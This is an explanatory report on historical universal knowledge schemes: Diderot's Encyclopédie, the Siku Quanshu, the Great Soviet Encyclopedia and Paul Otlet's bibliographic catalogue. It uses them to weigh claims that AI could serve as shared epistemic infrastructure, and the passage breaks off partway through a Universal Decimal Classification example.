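# Universal knowledge projects and what they suggest about AI as shared epistemic infrastructure

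## What a universal knowledge scheme is, and why AI raises the question again

A universal knowledge scheme is a project that sets out to collect, order or summarise all knowledge, or all knowledge of one broad kind, for general use. Encyclopedias are the familiar form, but a library that tries to hold every book also counts, as does a catalogue of everything in print. Such projects go back more than two thousand years, and most have not reached their stated aim. Several groups now propose that artificial intelligence could change the outcome.

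The ambition to collect all knowledge has taken very different forms. The Greek kings of Egypt founded the Library of Alexandria to gather the books of the known world, and the chapter *The Pursuit of the Universal Encyclopedia* notes that modern planners like to name it as their ancestor. In *As We May Think* (1945), the American engineer Vannevar Bush described the "memex", a desk that would hold a person's whole library on microfilm and let the owner permanently link any two items. Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext" in the 1960s for writing that branches and links, planned Xanadu as one worldwide library in which anybody could publish, connect and quote.

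Planners have often wanted these schemes to do more than serve as reference works. The French social thinker Henri Saint-Simon forecast that France and England would reach lasting peace within a year of starting a new encyclopedia together. Wolf (1995) reported in *The Curse of Xanadu* that Xanadu's backers hoped to eliminate scientific ignorance and cure political misunderstandings. Current plans to use AI to help societies understand their situation and act together stem from the same hope, though some of their writers promise less. *A Full Epistemic Stack*, a proposal for an AI-assisted knowledge commons, states flatly that such a system would not save the world on its own.

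### Schemes and infrastructure

A society may or may not come to depend on a knowledge scheme that people build. The shared institutions and tools it does depend on to find, check, store and pass on knowledge are called its epistemic infrastructure. Hedstrom and King (2006), in *Epistemic infrastructure in the rise of the knowledge economy*, wrote of structures that enable people and societies "to know what they know and to do what they do", a phrase that Chen (2025) takes up in *Beyond Tools*, a study of AI in schools. For King, the traditional core of this infrastructure is the systematic collecting done by libraries, archives and museums, which Wikipedia and other crowdsourced projects are now changing. Edwards's 2010 definition, which *Sustaining Knowledge Infrastructures* (2025) adopts, puts more emphasis on routine, describing networks of people, objects and institutions that regularly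 produce particular kinds of knowledge, such as weather forecasts or labour statistics. In both accounts, the staff and their habits matter as much as the stored documents.

Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, argued that a system is infrastructure only in relation to what some group of people regularly does. The water supply is infrastructure for a cook, who uses it to make dinner and hardly thinks about it, but not for a plumber, whose job is to work on the pipes.

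They listed eight properties of infrastructure. It is built into other structures and technologies. It supports a task without having to be set up again each time, and it reaches beyond a single occasion or place. Newcomers learn it as they join a group. It shapes the group's conventions and is shaped by them, as with typists and the QWERTY keyboard. It connects to other tools through common standards. It is built on what already exists, which is why optical fibres run along old railway lines. People notice it mostly when it breaks.

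Star and Ruhleder drew their evidence from the Worm Community System, a digital library for about 1,400 biologists, in some 120 laboratories, who studied the tiny worm *C. elegans*. It held a genetic map, research notes, a directory of scientists and the field's newsletter, with links between many of the parts. Several biologists worked closely with the designers, who built their requests into the software. Star and Ruhleder visited 25 laboratories and met more than 100 biologists over about three years. Most of the biologists liked the system, but most had not signed on. Many used Gopher and Mosaic instead, which were early tools for browsing the internet, and the system never became the field's central resource. This was one small community in the early 1990s, but it had advantages that no universal scheme can count on. Its users knew one another and shared a subject, and some had told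 the designers what they wanted.

A system that does become infrastructure acquires influence that its users rarely notice. Cardwell, Joks and Law point out that people find it easiest to learn things through the infrastructure they already have, so it shapes what they come to know. This influence gives people reason to compete for control of it. It also explains why *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) traces the dangers it describes to AI's entry into the infrastructure through which individuals and societies think and form beliefs.

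### What a language model does

The AI at issue is mostly language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to produce text. In the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token, slightly adjusts the model's parameters, which are the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses, to train the model to follow instructions. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude is a language model with a conversational interface and, usually, tools such as web search.

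What a model retains from its training text is stored in its parameters, and researchers call it parametric knowledge. It has no pages or entries that a reader could look up or correct. An assistant that answers from training alone draws on this knowledge without any record of which document a given statement came from. It can name a source if a user asks for one, but it generates the name in the same way as the rest of the answer.

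An assistant that searches the web sends queries to a search engine, receives the text of some pages as additional input, and composes an answer from them, normally with links. Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears with ordinary search results, is a common example. This approach gives the user provenance, the record of where a claim came from and what evidence supports it. Chen objects, however, that a ready summary skips the work of gathering several sources, judging their credibility, and putting together an interpretation, which a plain list of results left to the reader.

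A fabricated answer, or "hallucination", is an unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, such as a court case that never took place or an invented article attributed to a real scholar. This can happen because models are trained to produce likely continuations of text, and a false sentence about an obscure subject can look as likely as a true one. Search reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because an assistant can misreport the page it links to, and the page itself can be wrong.

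LLMpedia, a research project, is an encyclopedia that language models write from their training alone, with no retrieval. Its entry on Project Xanadu, generated by the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2, carries a warning about inaccuracies and hallucinations. The entry dates Nelson's project to 1960, which matches Wolf's account, but a reader who had only the entry could not tell whether the date was invented.

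### The claim about AI

Earlier schemes relied on people to read each new work, decide where it belonged, check it against what the scheme already held, and revisit it as knowledge changed. Bush saw that this scaled badly. In *As We May Think*, he wrote that a scholar who can reach only one useful item a week will hardly keep up with the current scene. Yet even his memex left people to link the items, and Bush expected "a new profession of trail blazers" to do this work.

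The comparison with older schemes comes from the claim that AI can now do the reading, sorting and checking that those schemes lacked the resources to do. *A Full Epistemic Stack* describes some pieces of a shared knowledge layer as already practical, others as close, and the rest as a stretch for present models.

The claim is strong if labour costs held the earlier schemes back. If they failed for other reasons, making reading cheaper does not remove those reasons. The same writers concede that many overambitious projects in this field achieved very few of their aims, and they suspect that the hardest part is distribution and uptake, meaning how much the intended users actually use a scheme. The Worm Community System fits that suspicion well.

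AI also adds to the work of checking. *Four Ps for Building Massive Collective Knowledge Systems*, a November 2025 essay by a computer scientist who builds such systems, describes an internet filling with machine-made text and warns that models get worse when developers train them on other models' output. It quotes an earlier *Nature* comment, which the essayist also worked on, that called the growing number of problematic papers, including AI-generated fakes, an existential crisis for evidence synthesis (combining many studies into one finding). The comment also suggested that AI might rescue the practice. AI makes checking easier but also gives people more to check, and it is not obvious which effect is larger.

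### Five questions for every case

The historical record can help to settle whether labour was the real obstacle, provided that each scheme faces the same questions.

1. Who paid for it, and for how long?
2. How did it sort its knowledge?
3. Who held authority, meaning the recognised standing to decide what the scheme included and what it stated as true?
4. Who tried to control its content?
5. Who used it?

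The phrase "for how long" matters because a scheme needs maintenance, the continuing work of correcting and updating it. *Sustaining Knowledge Infrastructures* urges managers to ask first why their project should last at all. Maintaining an AI model is unfamiliar work because nobody can correct its parameters the way an editor corrects an entry. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) proposes a public log of significant model updates and a way to retract outputs that prove false.

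Money alone does not get a scheme finished, as Xanadu shows. According to *The Electronic Labyrinth*, Nelson announced in 1974 that the software would be ready by 1976, and by 1987 the date had moved to 1988. Early in 1988 the software company Autodesk bought the Xanadu Operating Company. Autodesk's founder, John Walker, was among the admirers who, in Wolf's account, put millions of dollars and years of effort into the project. The software was still unreleased when Wolf wrote in 1995, and an incomplete version came out in 1998.

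Sorting means classification, the categories and relations a scheme uses to arrange what it holds. In *As We May Think*, Bush blamed it for much of the difficulty of using libraries. Under ordinary indexing, an item sits in one place, and a reader works down to it from subclass to subclass, then starts again from outside to find the next item. The memex would instead have let its owner link items into "trails". Bush imagined an owner who wonders why the short Turkish bow outdid the English longbow in the Crusades. The owner links an encyclopedia article to a passage in a history, branches off into textbooks on elasticity, adds a page of notes, and years later copies the whole trail for a friend's machine. A language model moves further from classification, because it has no categories that an ordinary reader can inspect. Its users avoid the clumsiness of a classification but lose the chance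 to argue with it.

Authority is easily confused with control. An editor who rejects a bad article exercises authority, whereas political capture occurs when a government, owner or faction controls a scheme's content for its own ends, with or without the editors' cooperation. Authority raises difficulties even when everyone acts in good faith. Herzog, in *Why Democracies Need Epistemic Infrastructures*, notes that democratic governments have to use expert knowledge without letting experts make their decisions. Not every restriction is a form of capture. Poachers would use open records of where rare species live, so *Four Ps* argues for sharing such data selectively.

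### Four meanings of success

Calling a scheme a success may mean that its builders finished it, somebody maintained it, its intended readers used it, or it stayed free of outside control. A scheme can succeed in one of these ways and fail in the others. Scholars completed the *Siku Quanshu*, a vast collection of Chinese texts, but they worked under the direction of the emperor who ordered it. Paul Otlet and his colleagues in Brussels built a catalogue with millions of entries, but the Belgian government later withdrew its funding. The designers of the Worm Community System finished it and biologists praised it, but they mostly did not use it.

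The sharpest contrast is between Xanadu and the World Wide Web. Nelson wanted Xanadu's links to survive changes to a document and every quotation to show its origin. The Web guaranteed neither, and he thought it trivialised the idea. Stevens (2023), in *Code and Critique*, records that he has long regarded it as a deeply problematic version of his own invention. He had a point about provenance, but people adopted the Web anyway. An AI assistant could likewise attract a very large public while keeping a poor record of where its statements come from.

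### The choice of cases

This report draws its evidence from ten cases. Six are historical: the French *Encyclopédie* paired with the *Siku Quanshu*, Otlet's catalogue, H. G. Wells's plan for a "World Brain", the common-sense database Cyc, Google Books, and Wikipedia. Four are current: Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by an AI model; AI assistants used for everyday reference; systems such as Community Notes that look for agreement among people who usually disagree; and proposals for a shared layer of AI-checked claims.

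The ten cases were chosen to differ in funder, period and outcome. Their money came from subscribers, an emperor, governments, companies and donors, and they date from the eighteenth century to 2026. They are not a random sample, because schemes that collapsed early tend to leave few records and famous ones attract historians. They therefore cannot be used to estimate how likely a new scheme is to fail, but they can show how particular failures came about. If the same failure occurs under both a commercial publisher and an emperor, it is hard to blame on one kind of funding. The comparison is weakest on maintenance because the AI cases are so young. Volunteers have kept Wikipedia going for a quarter of a century, while Grokipedia opened only in October 2025.

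## The Encyclopédie and the Siku Quanshu: one sold to subscribers, one ordered by an emperor

Two of the largest knowledge projects ever completed date from the second half of the eighteenth century. In Paris, Denis Diderot and the mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert edited the *Encyclopédie*, an illustrated encyclopedia of the sciences, arts and trades published in 28 volumes between 1751 and 1772. In Beijing, the Qianlong emperor set up an office in 1773 to compile the *Siku Quanshu*, or Complete Library of the Four Treasuries, and his scholars finished the first copy early in 1782. More than 150 contributors wrote new articles for the *Encyclopédie*, whereas the *Siku Quanshu* is a library of some 3,500 existing books that copyists wrote out by hand.

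Subscribers paid for the Encyclopédie and an emperor paid for the Siku Quanshu, so comparing them is a fair test of the common belief that a knowledge project stays independent when the market funds it and falls under political control when a state does.

### Selling the Encyclopédie

The *Encyclopédie* began as a safe business venture. André-François Le Breton, a Paris printer, made much of his money from the *Almanach royal*, an annual directory of the kingdom's notables. In 1745 he set out to publish a French translation of Ephraim Chambers's *Cyclopaedia*, a successful English reference work. He quarrelled with his first partners and came to blows with one. *André-François Le Breton, initiateur et libraire en chef de l'Encyclopédie* (Kafker and Loveland, 2016) describes the partnership that replaced the first, in which Le Breton held half and three other booksellers a sixth each. The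 new partners expected to publish five volumes in three and a half years. Diderot and d'Alembert took over as editors in October 1747, and the plan kept growing under them.

The publishers needed subscribers' money to produce the *Encyclopédie*. Their prospectus of November 1750 offered eight volumes of text and two of plates for 372 livres. A subscriber put down 60 livres, paid 36 more on receiving the first volume, and then paid for the later ones as they arrived. More than a thousand people had subscribed by the end of April 1751, two months before the first volume appeared, according to the *Chronologie générale* from ARTFL, the University of Chicago project that put the work online. Diderot had assured them that the manuscript was complete. Curran (2019) points out in *How Diderot's Encyclopedia Challenged the King* that it did not exist, though such fibs were normal in a prospectus.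 The finished set cost subscribers 980 livres, and one of them, the writer Pierre-Joseph Luneau de Boisjermain, began a long lawsuit over the price in 1769.

Most of the others seem to have thought it worth the money. The publishers planned to print 1,625 copies of each volume but printed 2,075 of the first. By February 1754 they had raised the print run to 4,225 and were reprinting the early volumes to match. Darnton (1973), in *The Encyclopedie Wars of Prerevolutionary France*, puts the gross profit on this first edition at about 2.5 million livres, and Kafker and Loveland think the net profit may have passed two million. A locksmith or carpenter earned 15 livres in a good week. At the resale prices of the 1770s, a set was worth 93 weeks of those wages, or about 3,500 loaves of bread, so the early buyers were rich. More than half of them lived abroad, since the French government would not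 let the book sell openly.

### Theology under reason

*The Pursuit of the Universal Encyclopedia* quotes Diderot's aim of gathering the knowledge that "now lies scattered over the face of the earth". He and d'Alembert put their 74,000 articles in alphabetical order, but they also needed to explain how the articles were related. D'Alembert did this in the "Preliminary Discourse" that opened the first volume, and Diderot drew the relations as a large folding chart, the tree of knowledge.

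The argument starts from the English philosopher John Locke's view that all our ideas come through the senses. The mind then remembers what it receives, reasons about it and imagines. Each of these faculties gives rise to a branch of learning, and every subject belongs to one of the three. Memory gives rise to history, reason to philosophy, and imagination to poetry, which here includes the fine arts.

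The editors took this division from Francis Bacon's *Advancement of Learning* (1605). Bacon had put theology on a separate level, outside the three human faculties, but Diderot moved religion under reason, as a part of philosophy. On that view, any reader who can follow an argument may examine religion, not only those with standing to interpret revelation. Curran calls this more subversive than Diderot's other change, which raised the manual trades towards the level of the fine arts.

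D'Alembert's theory that ideas come from the senses had a similar effect. Schwab (1995), in *Translator's Introduction to the Preliminary Discourse*, explains that priests and traditionalists had long defended religion, politics and morality from criticism by holding that God had planted their first principles in the mind. Descartes's doctrine of innate ideas left room for that defence. D'Alembert's theory removed it, because an idea that came from the senses can be analysed like any other.

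The first critic, the Jesuit Guillaume-François Berthier, did not mention any of this. In January 1751 he complained in his order's journal that Diderot had copied Bacon without proper credit. The trouble became serious the following winter, when the theologians of the Sorbonne condemned as heretical a doctoral thesis they had already passed. Its author, the abbé de Prades, contributed to the *Encyclopédie*, and the thesis included whole paragraphs of the "Preliminary Discourse". On 7 February 1752 the king's council suppressed the first two volumes, accusing the editors of undermining royal authority as well as religion.

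It is harder to tell how much the tree itself influenced readers, since they could look up an article without ever unfolding the chart. The cross-references probably mattered more in use. About 23,000 articles had at least one, and there were almost 62,000 in all. Some deliberately sent the reader to an article that contradicted the one they had just read. Curran also sees subversion in the alphabetical order, which could place a sacred subject beside the making of brass. That argument is weaker, because Chambers and the Catholic dictionary-makers had also used alphabetical order without causing alarm.

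### An official who worked around his own orders

French publishers then needed a privilege, a royal licence that permitted a book and gave its holder the sole right to print it. From the end of 1750, Chrétien-Guillaume de Lamoignon de Malesherbes ran this system as director of the book trade. In 1752 it was his job to seize Diderot's papers. According to Diderot's daughter, whom Chartier (2011) quotes in *L'éditeur comme censeur*, Malesherbes warned her father that he would order the search the next day. She says that when Diderot protested that he could not find anyone safe to take so many manuscripts at such short notice, Malesherbes told him to send them to Malesherbes's own house, where nobody would look. According to ARTFL's chronology, the papers may have gone to the house of Malesherbes's father, the chancellor. By May the government had quietly allowed the editors to resume. In *Avertissement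 des Editeurs*, the notice at the front of the third volume, d'Alembert wrote that the government had seemed to want the enterprise to go on.

The second crisis was worse. After a man named Damiens stabbed Louis XV in January 1757, the authorities became much harsher towards subversive writing. That November d'Alembert's article on Geneva praised the city's pastors for views so liberal that the pastors took offence. In 1758 Claude-Adrien Helvétius, a friend of the editors, published a materialist treatise, *De l'esprit*, and enemies of both books began to speak of a plot against the Church. The Paris high court took up the case in January 1759, and on 8 March the king's council revoked the privilege and banned further sale or reprinting. D'Alembert left the project for good. In July the council ordered the publishers to pay back 72 livres to each of some 4,000 subscribers, more than 275,000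 livres in all.

Malesherbes saved the work a second time. He took in the manuscripts again and kept the refund order from circulating widely. In September the publishers received a new privilege for volumes of engraved plates, and they could put the subscribers' money toward these. Malesherbes also let them print the remaining ten volumes of text inside France, on condition that the title page named a bookseller in Neuchâtel, in what is now Switzerland. No subscriber asked for a refund, perhaps out of loyalty, though many may have barely heard of the order.

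Malesherbes had both intellectual and commercial reasons. He later wrote that a man who had read only books with the government's express approval would be almost a century behind his contemporaries. Strict censorship also sent business to presses in Holland and Switzerland. His office made growing use of "tacit permissions", which let a book appear even if it could not decently carry the king's approval. Chartier gives a yearly average of 17 between 1730 and 1746 and 79 between 1751 and 1763.

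None of this gave anyone a right to publish. In the thirty years from 1750, the police put 383 writers, printers and booksellers in the Bastille, about two-fifths of all its prisoners in the period. Authors and printers had no way to know in advance whether the authorities would tolerate a book.

### The printer's secret cuts

After 1759 the *Encyclopédie* had no legal existence, so no royal censor read the last ten volumes. Kafker and Loveland point out that this increased Le Breton's danger. He was printing an illegal book, partly with his own money, and if it gave offence, he would have no censor's signature to show.

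Le Breton, the printer, did the censoring himself. After Diderot had read the proofs of each article and marked them as ready for the press, Le Breton and an associate, Louis-Claude Brullé, struck out or rewrote what looked dangerous before printing. Diderot learned of it only in November 1764, when he looked something up in one of the printed volumes. He wrote Le Breton a furious letter, accusing him of having massacred the work of twenty honest men who had given their labour for nothing. Diderot had not thought to guard against the printer, though nine years earlier, in his article on encyclopedias, he had advised future editors to send the official censors printed sheets, never the manuscript, so that a signature on each sheet would prove that nobody had changed the text.

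Nobody could measure the damage until the twentieth century. The censored proofs were in an extra volume bound with a set of the *Encyclopédie* that surfaced in Russia, and the American collector Douglas Gordon bought the set in 1933. According to Selbst's *18th Volume*, it contains 284 pages of proofs from 46 articles, with some 12,800 words altered, inserted or deleted. Le Breton removed the articles on toleration and on the Christian sects entirely, along with a passage on scholastic theology. He also cut heavily into the article on Pyrrhonism, the ancient school of scepticism, where Diderot had made his plainest case for free thought. In the article on Machiavelli's doctrines he deleted only one word, which described the founders of Christianity as dull, and left in place the statement that Machiavelli would sooner be in hell than in heaven with them.

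Selbst thinks Le Breton probably censored only the 46 articles. They make up about three per cent of the 9,000 pages in those volumes, and the regular page numbers and columns suggest that nobody removed much else. Kafker and Loveland are less sure. Diderot complained in 1764 that Le Breton had disfigured his article "Intendant", on the king's provincial administrators, and no proof of that article survives. The percentage of pages is a poor measure of the damage, because the cuts fell on religion and toleration, subjects on which the editors already felt they could say too little.

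Le Breton had reason to be afraid. In April 1766 he spent a week in the Bastille for sending a few finished copies to the court at Versailles without permission. But no official had told him what to take out. When a government pressures a private operator, as some now pressure Wikipedia and the companies that make AI models, the published orders will not show what the operator removed to be safe.

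### Collecting the books of an empire

At the start of 1772 the Qianlong emperor told his provincial governors to search for rare books and report what they found, but they were slow to do so. Late that year Zhu Yun, an education official, suggested also using the *Yongle Dadian*, a manuscript encyclopedia that scholars of the previous dynasty, the Ming, had finished in 1408. They had transcribed thousands of older works into it, many of which had since been lost. The emperor agreed and opened the editorial office in 1773. Ji Yun and Lu Xixiong became its chief editors.

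Private collectors had good reason to hesitate, because the dynasty had executed people over their writings. The emperor promised that owners would come to no harm and would get their books back after copying. He also offered rewards, and four collectors who had each sent in more than 500 titles received a set of the *Gujin Tushu Jicheng*, a printed encyclopedia of 10,000 chapters.

The editors received more than ten thousand titles. They copied about 3,500 in full (the exact count depends on how one divides composite works), described nearly 6,800 more only in the catalogue, and rejected the rest. The resulting *Annotated Catalogue*, with a critical notice of each title it lists, became a standard guide to Chinese literature.

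The "four treasuries" in the Siku Quanshu's name are the library's four divisions: the Confucian classics with their commentaries, the histories, the "masters" (philosophy, but also medicine, farming, mathematics and the arts), and literary collections. Chinese bibliographers had used this scheme for more than a thousand years. The editors divided it into 44 classes, and among the masters they ranked the Confucians first and the Buddhists and Daoists last. They left out popular novels and plays. They included Jesuit missionaries' translations of European geometry and astronomy, but the missionaries' theology got at best a critical notice in the catalogue. Diderot's tree caused a dispute because it moved the approved doctrine from its accustomed place, while Ji Yun's classification kept the approved doctrine at the top and troubled nobody in power.

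Each set of the Siku Quanshu filled about 36,000 slim volumes, or some 2.3 million pages. The court recruited around 3,800 copyists, largely from men who had failed the civil service examinations, and had each of them write a thousand characters a day for five years. Their main compensation was a minor official post at the end, which only a state could offer. The first four sets went to imperial palaces in the north. Three more, finished later in the 1780s, went to libraries in Yangzhou, Zhenjiang and Hangzhou, where scholars could read and copy them.

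The emperor's project also saved books. From the *Yongle Dadian* the editors recovered nearly 400 works that had otherwise disappeared, including the *Old History of the Five Dynasties*, a main source for tenth-century China. The scholar Dai Zhen used it to reassemble a complete text of the *Nine Chapters on the Mathematical Art*, the founding work of Chinese mathematics. Only about 400 of the *Yongle Dadian*'s 11,000 volumes survived later fires, thefts and wars, so much of what the editors copied would otherwise be lost.

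### The search for books becomes a search for sedition

In 1774 the emperor remarked that it was strange that none of the thousands of books he had received contained anything offensive, and he told his governors to look again. The Qing rulers were Manchus, a people from the north-east who had conquered China in the seventeenth century, and many Ming writers had insulted them. Officials now searched for such passages, and for insults to earlier northern peoples, especially the Jurchens, from whom the Manchus claimed descent. They sent condemned books and their wooden printing blocks to the capital for burning.

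The editors kept other texts but altered them. In a famous poem traditionally attributed to Yue Fei, a twelfth-century general who fought the Jurchens, the speaker vows to eat the flesh of the barbarians and drink the blood of the Xiongnu, an ancient steppe people. The *Siku Quanshu* version omits both images, and nothing in it shows that the editors changed the poem.

Fear made the officials zealous. In 1777 a scholar named Wang Xihou was accused over a dictionary in which he had criticised one sponsored by an earlier emperor and had printed emperors' personal names in full, which was forbidden. The governor of Jiangxi, until then an energetic collector of seditious books, recommended stripping Wang of his degree. The emperor thought this absurdly mild. He had Wang executed and dismissed the governor, which taught other governors that leniency was dangerous.

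Estimates of the losses differ. Goodrich (1935), in *The Literary Inquisition of Ch'ien-lung*, found about 2,300 titles listed for complete suppression and about 350 more for partial suppression. Guy (1987), in *The Emperor's Four Treasuries*, gives about 2,400 works destroyed and four or five hundred altered. Some later Chinese counts exceed 3,000 titles and reach around 150,000 copies. Part of the gap arises because not every listed title was lost, since many condemned works survived in private hands or in Japan. No count includes the books that frightened owners burned at home. Even on the lowest of these figures, the campaign condemned about two titles for every three that the editors copied.

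Historians disagree about what the emperor intended. Goodrich treated the Siku Quanshu largely as a means of finding books to destroy. Guy argued that the purge grew in stages, out of the emperor's suspicions, the ambitions and fears of provincial officials, and scholars' quarrels about which learning deserved respect. The dates support Guy's account, since the order of 1772 asked for valuable books and the demand for seditious ones followed more than two years later. But this did not protect owners who had trusted the first order, because the authorities could use the same inventory that helped editors preserve rare books to identify who owned them.

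The emperor's control did not produce a text that satisfied him either. In 1787, with the library complete, he found a work by Li Qing, a historian of the previous century, that compared an early Qing emperor with the last Ming one. He had Li's books removed from the shelves and ordered the sets checked again, making the officials who had let the errors through pay for part of the work.

### Scissors and paste: the Great Soviet Encyclopedia

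The Soviet state shared Qianlong's ambitions and also had a printing industry. The first edition of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* appeared between 1926 and 1947, in 65 volumes, and its editors struggled to keep up with political changes. Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik who sat on the original editorial board, died by firing squad in 1938. In 1949 the government ordered a second edition to present the world from the Party's standpoint and show the superiority of socialist culture. Volume five, published in 1950, included a long, admiring article on Lavrentiy Beria, who had run Stalin's secret police, and a full-page portrait of him.

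Beria lost the struggle to succeed Stalin, and his rivals had him arrested in June 1953 and shot that December. Early in 1954, the publisher of the Great Soviet Encyclopedia sent subscribers a letter recommending that they cut out the Beria pages and portrait with scissors or a razor blade and paste in the enclosed replacements. The new pages greatly expanded neighbouring entries, including the one on the Bering Sea. Libraries abroad received the packet too, and some kept the old pages beside the new. These readers had also paid by subscription, but this gave them no say over the contents because the state owned the only publisher.

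### What the market did, and what it did not

In France the subscribers' money helped indirectly, because banning the *Encyclopédie* would have ruined several Paris businesses and handed a profitable book to foreigners. This gave a sympathetic official an argument, though no one was obliged to listen to him. A less friendly official could have carried out the orders of 1759 as written, and the work would have stopped at its seventh volume, with the letter G. The publishers were lucky again in 1762, when the high court of Paris, for its own reasons, moved against the Jesuits, their most persistent enemies.

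Once the book was respectable, its owners used the state against competitors. Charles-Joseph Panckoucke, a Paris publisher, bought the plates and the reprint rights in 1768. A few years into the next reign, he had the support of ministers and police officials, and he used it against a group of publishers in Lausanne and Bern who were selling a cheaper edition. Darnton follows the campaign through the publishers' letters. An agent of Panckoucke's allies traced the rivals' smuggling route across the Swiss border, Panckoucke passed the details to the authorities, and the police seized the crates. In 1780 the rivals paid 24,000 livres for permission to sell in France. The privilege system that had nearly ended the *Encyclopédie* was by then protecting a monopoly on it. Some Swiss printers used the official protection to slip forbidden books into the same shipments.

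The market distributed the Encyclopédie much more widely than the court distributed the Siku Quanshu. The four main editions of Diderot's text came to a little over 20,000 sets, while Qianlong's library existed in seven copies, of which readers outside the court could consult three. The price of the Encyclopédie fell with each edition, from 980 livres to 231, and the third and fourth editions were also smaller in format. Darnton estimates that between 14,000 and 16,000 sets were in France by 1789. A list of subscribers to the middle-priced edition in Besançon, a garrison and law-court town, has 137 names, mostly nobles, lawyers, officials and clergy. Even the cheapest edition cost a skilled workman more than fifteen weeks' wages, and Darnton warns that a list of buyers does not show who read the book or what they thought of it.

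Those numbers affected each work's chances of survival. British and French troops burned one palace set in 1860, and the Taiping civil war destroyed the sets at Yangzhou and Zhenjiang and much of the one at Hangzhou. No single army could have destroyed so large a share of the *Encyclopédie*'s sets. But reprinting also repeats any flaws in the source copy. The publishers in Geneva, Neuchâtel and Lausanne had only Le Breton's printed text to work from, so they reproduced his cuts in some 16,000 more sets.

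## Paul Otlet's catalogue of everything published

In the 1890s two lawyers in Brussels, Paul Otlet and Henri La Fontaine, set out to list every book and article ever published, in any language, and to file the entries so that anyone could find out what existed on a given question. Otlet, the son of a businessman who was losing his fortune, disliked the law and wanted to do something useful for science. La Fontaine was a Socialist senator and peace campaigner who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1913. They called their list the Universal Bibliographic Repertory, and by 1912 it filled nearly nine million index cards. The surviving cards are now in a museum in the Belgian town of Mons, and libraries around the world still use the number system that the two men developed to sort the cards.

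### A conference called in a hurry

Early in 1895 Otlet came across the Decimal Classification, in which the American librarian Melvil Dewey had given every subject a number. He and La Fontaine already ran a small office that listed new writing on law and sociology, and Dewey's numbers persuaded them that they could list everything published. Rayward (1975), in *The Universe of Information*, reconstructs the next few months from Otlet's archive. At the end of July they sent out invitations to an international conference that opened on 2 September, which left many foreign librarians no time to come. Between thirty and fifty people attended, most of them Belgians, and they approved the whole plan.

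The Royal Society of London, Britain's leading scientific academy, had been publishing a *Catalogue of Scientific Papers* since 1867 and could no longer afford to continue alone. In June 1895 a committee of the Society recommended holding an international conference in July 1896 to discuss a successor. Otlet and La Fontaine could not match the Society's prestige, so they hurried to have an organisation running before the delegates met.

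The Brussels conference founded the International Institute of Bibliography, an association that anyone could join for ten francs. Less than two weeks later a royal decree created an International Office of Bibliography to do the work. Otlet ran both. The Belgian government gave the Office 10,000 francs in 1895 and 15,000 in 1896, and then free rooms in a museum building. The government kept La Fontaine off the governing committee because of his politics, though he soon became the Office's director. Neither Otlet nor La Fontaine took a salary. Most international societies of the time had only an unpaid secretary and some old reports, and Rayward judges that the Belgian state gave this one an unusually secure start.

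### Nine million cards

Otlet's staff wrote very little of the Repertory themselves. They collected printed catalogues, cut them into single entries, pasted each entry on a card, added a classification number and filed the card in a drawer. In August 1896 four women were cutting up the Royal Society's catalogue and producing about 2,000 cards a day, which their supervisor thought too few. Later they worked through the catalogues of the British Museum and the French national library. The Library of Congress sent two copies of every card it printed, in exchange for the Institute's publications. Some journals and learned societies also agreed to publish their bibliographies in a form ready for pasting. By 1912 the staff had drawn on nearly 2,000 sources.

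The Repertory held 1.5 million cards in 1897 and 6.3 million in July 1903. After that it grew by about 300,000 a year, less than half the earlier pace. Many works had one card under the author and another under the subject, so nine million cards represented far fewer works. The author and subject files also did not match, because the staff had compiled them from different sources, so a reader who found a book under its author might not find it under its subject.

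French librarians had attacked the plan at once. Otlet proposed to sell copies of 100,000 cards a year for 800 francs, and he hoped to have three million cards soon. Franz Funck-Brentano, of the Arsenal Library in Paris, calculated that a subscriber would need thirty years to receive those three million, a quarter of them faulty by Otlet's own estimate. Meanwhile, authors around the world would produce perhaps 600,000 new items a year. The historian Charles-Victor Langlois doubted that governments would commit to paying indefinitely for uncertain benefits, and he advised the Belgians to stay with law and sociology.

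Langlois and others also complained that the Repertory would contain only titles, with no judgement of the works. Otlet replied that bibliographers who select works have to guess what later readers will want, so it was safer to list everything. Because a card recorded only that a work existed, nobody in Brussels had to decide whether the work was true, and the Office avoided the disputes over authority that had troubled Diderot. This probably helps explain why no government or church tried to control what the catalogue included.

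### One fact, one card

Otlet saw the list as a beginning. In an 1892 essay he had complained that writers pad the little that is new in a book with repetition and fine language. He proposed to break each article or chapter into facts, interpretations, statistics and sources, copy each item onto a separate card, and file the cards by subject. A reader could then find everything known on a point without opening the books, and an editor could update the file by adding a card instead of reprinting a volume. Otlet later called this rule of one piece of information per card the monographic principle. Some current proposals would use AI to split texts in the same way.

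From 1907 the Office tried something close to it, with folders on particular subjects that held nearly a quarter of a million cuttings, letters, photographs, prospectuses, menus and other pieces by 1912. Otlet also set up small offices for fisheries, hunting, aeronautics and polar exploration, where staff copied out extracts by hand. By 1912 these offices had processed about 210,000 items, and in many cases they had reached only the literature of 1908 or 1909. Four people cutting and pasting catalogue entries could have produced that many in under four months, so here at least the labour of reading was plainly the obstacle.

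Extracting facts took judgement as well as labour. The French bibliographer Henri Stein had insisted in the 1890s that "one must read and understand and criticise", and his objection applies even more strongly to extracts than to titles. Someone has to decide which sentence in a paper deserves a card, and whether it still means the same thing out of context.

### How a number describes a subject

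Dewey divided knowledge into ten classes, each class into ten divisions, and so on. *Universal Decimal Classification*, a reference article hosted by the Croatian academic network CARNET, describes each number as a decimal fraction without the initial point. So 616 comes after 61 and before 62, and a librarian can add a new subject by adding a digit, without renumbering the subjects around it.

A plain list of numbers can't cover every combination of subjects, however. Between 1895 and 1899 Otlet, La Fontaine and their collaborators added a kind of grammar, in which punctuation marks attach a place, a date, a language or a second subject to the main number. The result is the Universal Decimal Classification, or UDC. The Great Exhibition of 1851 in London has the number 069.9(100)"1851"(410.11), which a reader decodes from left to right:

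- 069.9 means exhibitions. The 0 stands for general works, 06 for organisations, 069 for museums, and the 9 after the point for exhibitions.
- (100) is in round brackets, which mark a place. This one stands for all countries, so the exhibition was international.
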